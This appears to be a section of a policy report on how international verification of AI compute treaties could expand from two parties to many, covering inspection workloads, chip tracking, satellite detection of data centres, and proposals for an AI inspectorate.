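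The difficulty is getting every government to trust the device. Two governments can each take apart a few randomly chosen units and look for hidden functions. In a group of sixty governments, most would lack the laboratories to do this and would have to rely on the judgment of those that have them. A flaw in a standard design would also affect every site at once, so it may be safer to use two independent designs. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most optimistic experts estimate that hardware checks between states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to develop, while the most pessimistic consider them impossible.

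Access to national technical means becomes more unequal as the membership grows, because most of the new parties have no satellites or large intelligence services. Baker and colleagues add that national intelligence is hard for third parties to verify. Commercial satellite images narrow the gap between parties. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program for analysing satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A small state can buy similar images, so it could do some of its own searching for large sites. Smaller sites would be harder to find, because that takes informants, intercepted messages or electricity records, and a suspected state can withhold its electricity records.

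A single facility for testing models is the hardest part of verification to extend to more parties. With two governments, one can supply the computers while the other guards the room. With sixty, each may distrust the computers, the guards or the location. If every party had to approve the facility and each independently had a 98% chance of doing so, the chance of unanimous approval would be 96% with two parties but only 30% with sixty. Approval by a small group of states would be quicker, but the others would have to trust that group. Several regional facilities might satisfy more governments, but developers would have to take their models to more places, and the weights could be stolen at any of them. It might be better to run the most sensitive tests in front of a few governments and tell the rest only whether the model passed.

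### How the work grows without new signatories

Even if nobody else joins, inspectors may have to cover more sites each year. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Some of that growth goes into bigger buildings, which are easy to find. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If only the largest data centres could train dangerous models, inspectors' work would grow much more slowly than total compute.

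The smaller sites are more worrying, because a given capability needs less and less compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a far smaller model that matches a large one on several benchmarks. Matching scores don't prove that two models are equally capable, and nobody knows how fast the compute needed for a dangerous ability is falling. But if that compute halved every year, a run that takes 290,000 chips and about 400 megawatts today would take about 9,000 chips and 13 megawatts in five years. A year later it would take 6 megawatts, and satellites can't reliably pick out a site that small.

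Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, tracking new chips, and finding chips that are already hidden. Lower thresholds make all three harder, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because smaller sites need less conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large water-cooled machinery, which looks out of place on a building that size. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. They think a state trying to hide a site might succeed even with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

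The number of sites rises steeply as the minimum size falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. If 20,000 such sites had AI chips and the common inspectorate visited each as often as in the sixty-party example, it would need 800,000 inspector-days a year, nearly as many as full reciprocal inspection of the large sites would take. Inspectors would have to visit a small sample and rely on registries and devices for the rest.

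Low thresholds also bring in more states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the strict draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, would monitor any cluster with more than 16 H100s. At $30,000 a chip, 17 cost about half a million dollars, which many universities and medium-sized companies can afford. The draft suggests that intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s, and that national authorities would have to help inspectors find smaller sites. Verification would then depend on how honest and capable dozens of national governments are.

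Training across several sites has a similar effect. If it reduces efficiency as little as Harack and colleagues assume, a 400-megawatt run could use forty 10-megawatt sites, five in each of eight countries. Each country might consider its share too small to report. A treaty would need to apply to the total computing used to train a model, across all countries. Two governments can't work out that total without help from the states that host the sites.

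If the parties tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search each state thoroughly for hidden chips only once, when it joined. Hidden chips would also become less useful as they wore out and fell behind newer ones. It would help for chip-making states to join early, since every year of untracked production leaves more chips to look for later. However, *How to Catch a GPU* leaves out ordinary graphics cards and processors, and if developers learned to train powerful models on those, tracking specialised chips would no longer be enough.

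### Three proposals for a wider system

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate that relies first on continuous monitoring. They would model the organisation on the OPCW, especially its work with industry, and the technical side on the sensor network for the nuclear test ban. A Global AI Monitoring Network would collect electricity data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns, and measurements that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely and other sites when the data looked strange or a party asked. Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. The researchers favour automatic triggers because governments have been reluctant to accuse a state with a powerful protector.

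They raise two objections themselves, besides the difficulty of paying AI engineers. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas sarin has no civilian use, so inspectors would have to judge what a system could do as well as check what was on site. The organisation's procedures would also need constant revision, while those in the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely held up since 1997.

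Civilian use is a particular problem for automatic triggers. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers, according to Epoch AI, so most strange patterns would come from ordinary businesses. If the network watched 350 sites and each had a 0.1% chance a day of setting off a false trigger, there would be about 128 unnecessary challenge inspections a year. The parties could set the trigger higher, but then a careful cheat would find it easier to stay below it. The network would also have less reach than the one for the test ban. Earthquake sensors can pick up an explosion in a country that never signed, while most electricity and cloud records are available only if somebody in the country provides them, so the network could monitor little of what happens in a state outside the treaty.

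Belfield proposes building an "IAEA for AI" in stages. Government AI safety institutes would first test new models separately, then share methods and staff through their international network. Summits would turn the shared methods into common standards. A new agency would then check whether companies and governments met those standards. It would start with published documents and remote monitoring, and later carry out trial inspections of data centres. It would also help its members use AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology.

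The agency could offer states a powerful incentive, because a separate Secure Chips Agreement would let only those with certified AI regulation import advanced chips. The parties would give each chip an identity number, record who held it, and audit a random sample. Later they could add monitoring features to the chips.

Belfield answers three common criticisms of the comparison with the IAEA. The first is that governments don't agree on the danger, and he replies that testing models will produce evidence. The second is that AI is only software, and he replies that training the largest models takes huge amounts of equipment and power. The third is that the IAEA has failed, which he rejects. The point about equipment is convincing for training, but it hardly applies to finished models that anyone can copy. Belfield also says the plan would be much less attractive if training spread over many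 sites or algorithms became much more efficient. Two years later, both remain serious possibilities.

The politics look harder. The network of safety institutes that would grow into the agency consisted of the United States, its allies and partners, and the European Union. China might see the agency as a group for enforcing American export controls, especially since Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies jointly train the most advanced models. States that failed certification would have a reason to smuggle chips, or to buy them from China once it could make enough. Belfield also thinks the institutions may take years or decades to build, while the rules may need rewriting every year or two.

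He also describes an alternative from other researchers, an organisation that would certify national regulators rather than inspect data centres, much as international bodies do for aviation. In the sixty-party example, it would audit at most twenty governments with large data centres instead of 350 sites. That would save a lot of work, but it would be little use against a government that was helping its companies cheat.

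Chennery and colleagues would begin with oversight between two states and government oversight of AI laboratories, while preparing a wider inspectorate for later. This plan is the easiest to start because it needs only a few signatures and lets officials learn how to inspect an AI company before anyone has to defend the methods to sixty governments. It also fits the evidence that two states nearly always choose to inspect each other.

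But a government that inspects its own companies gives other governments little assurance, because it may want those companies to win. From the start, two-party rules would also leave out data centres rented in other countries. The two governments might design checks around their own secrets and industries, then present those checks to other governments as finished. Many states already resent the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for giving five countries a permanent special status, and they might refuse to join an AI treaty that did the same for two.

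The proposals differ mainly in what should come first, so governments could combine them. Since the United States and China have so far agreed only to talk and exchange warnings, starting with sixty parties seems unrealistic. It might be sensible to start with two-party checks on large sites and agreements to count chips in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, then add arrangements with the main host states. A common inspectorate would become worthwhile once several states that couldn't inspect for themselves needed convincing. Falling compute needs could shorten that timetable considerably, and if the two governments waited for ideal conditions before adding parties, small sites might already have spread.

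### Building a two-party system that others can join

The United States and China could make later expansion easier by agreeing on common data formats at the start, including a unit of computing. Epoch AI puts China's share of AI compute at about 10%, while *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put its share of all computing capacity at 21%, with 46% for the United States. If a treaty didn't define what it counted, it could start with a dispute over whether a party's first declaration was false. The two governments would also need a common serial number format and the same rules for recording sales, repairs and scrapped chips. A new member could then add its records to the register without new negotiations.

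Neutral equipment would help for the same reason. If American inspectors used secret American devices in China and Chinese inspectors used secret Chinese ones in the United States, a third state would have to choose whose to trust. An open design that several factories could build would avoid this, because new members could examine units themselves. The two original parties would have to give up some secrecy about how their devices worked, and the design would have to stay secure even if a cheater knew every detail.

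The hardest rules to write would be those on who sees what. One possible division is:

| Information | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| National totals and the yearly finding on compliance | every party |
| Serial numbers, owners and locations of chips | a small registry staff |
| Records of what a site's chips computed | the inspectors responsible for that site |
| Detailed results of tests on a model | the developer's government and the approved testers |
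| Evidence about a suspected violation | a panel chosen in advance, then more parties if the suspicion grows |

Under rules like these, a sixtieth member would learn the totals but would not get access to every data centre. The treaty should also state whether new members may see records from before they joined. If they may, the two original parties would have to assume from the first day that any future member, including a rival's ally, might read everything, and they would probably record less. Keeping old site records closed seems better, even though a new member would have to take the system's early years largely on trust.

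Inspection quotas should depend on the number of sites, as they did under the CFE Treaty. Voting rules would also need a planned change so that an accused state could no longer block a finding. The IAEA's board is one possible compromise, with 13 of its 35 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology and 22 filled by election. An AI council could reserve seats for states with the most compute or the main chip factories, but it would have to review the list often because those states may change.

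Every accession would also need an opening inventory. The new member would declare its existing chips, and inspectors would search for any it had left out and check the declaration against manufacturers' records. Any amnesty for smuggled chips should end on a fixed date, or states could keep smuggling until just before they joined. Argentina and Brazil brought in the IAEA within months, which shows that two parties can add outsiders quickly when they want to. Washington and Beijing would probably need more time, and arguing over the rights of states that might never join could delay the first agreement. To prepare for new members, the two governments would at first need to settle only the data formats, the device design and the rule on old records, because those would be the most expensive to change once thousands of data centres were using them.
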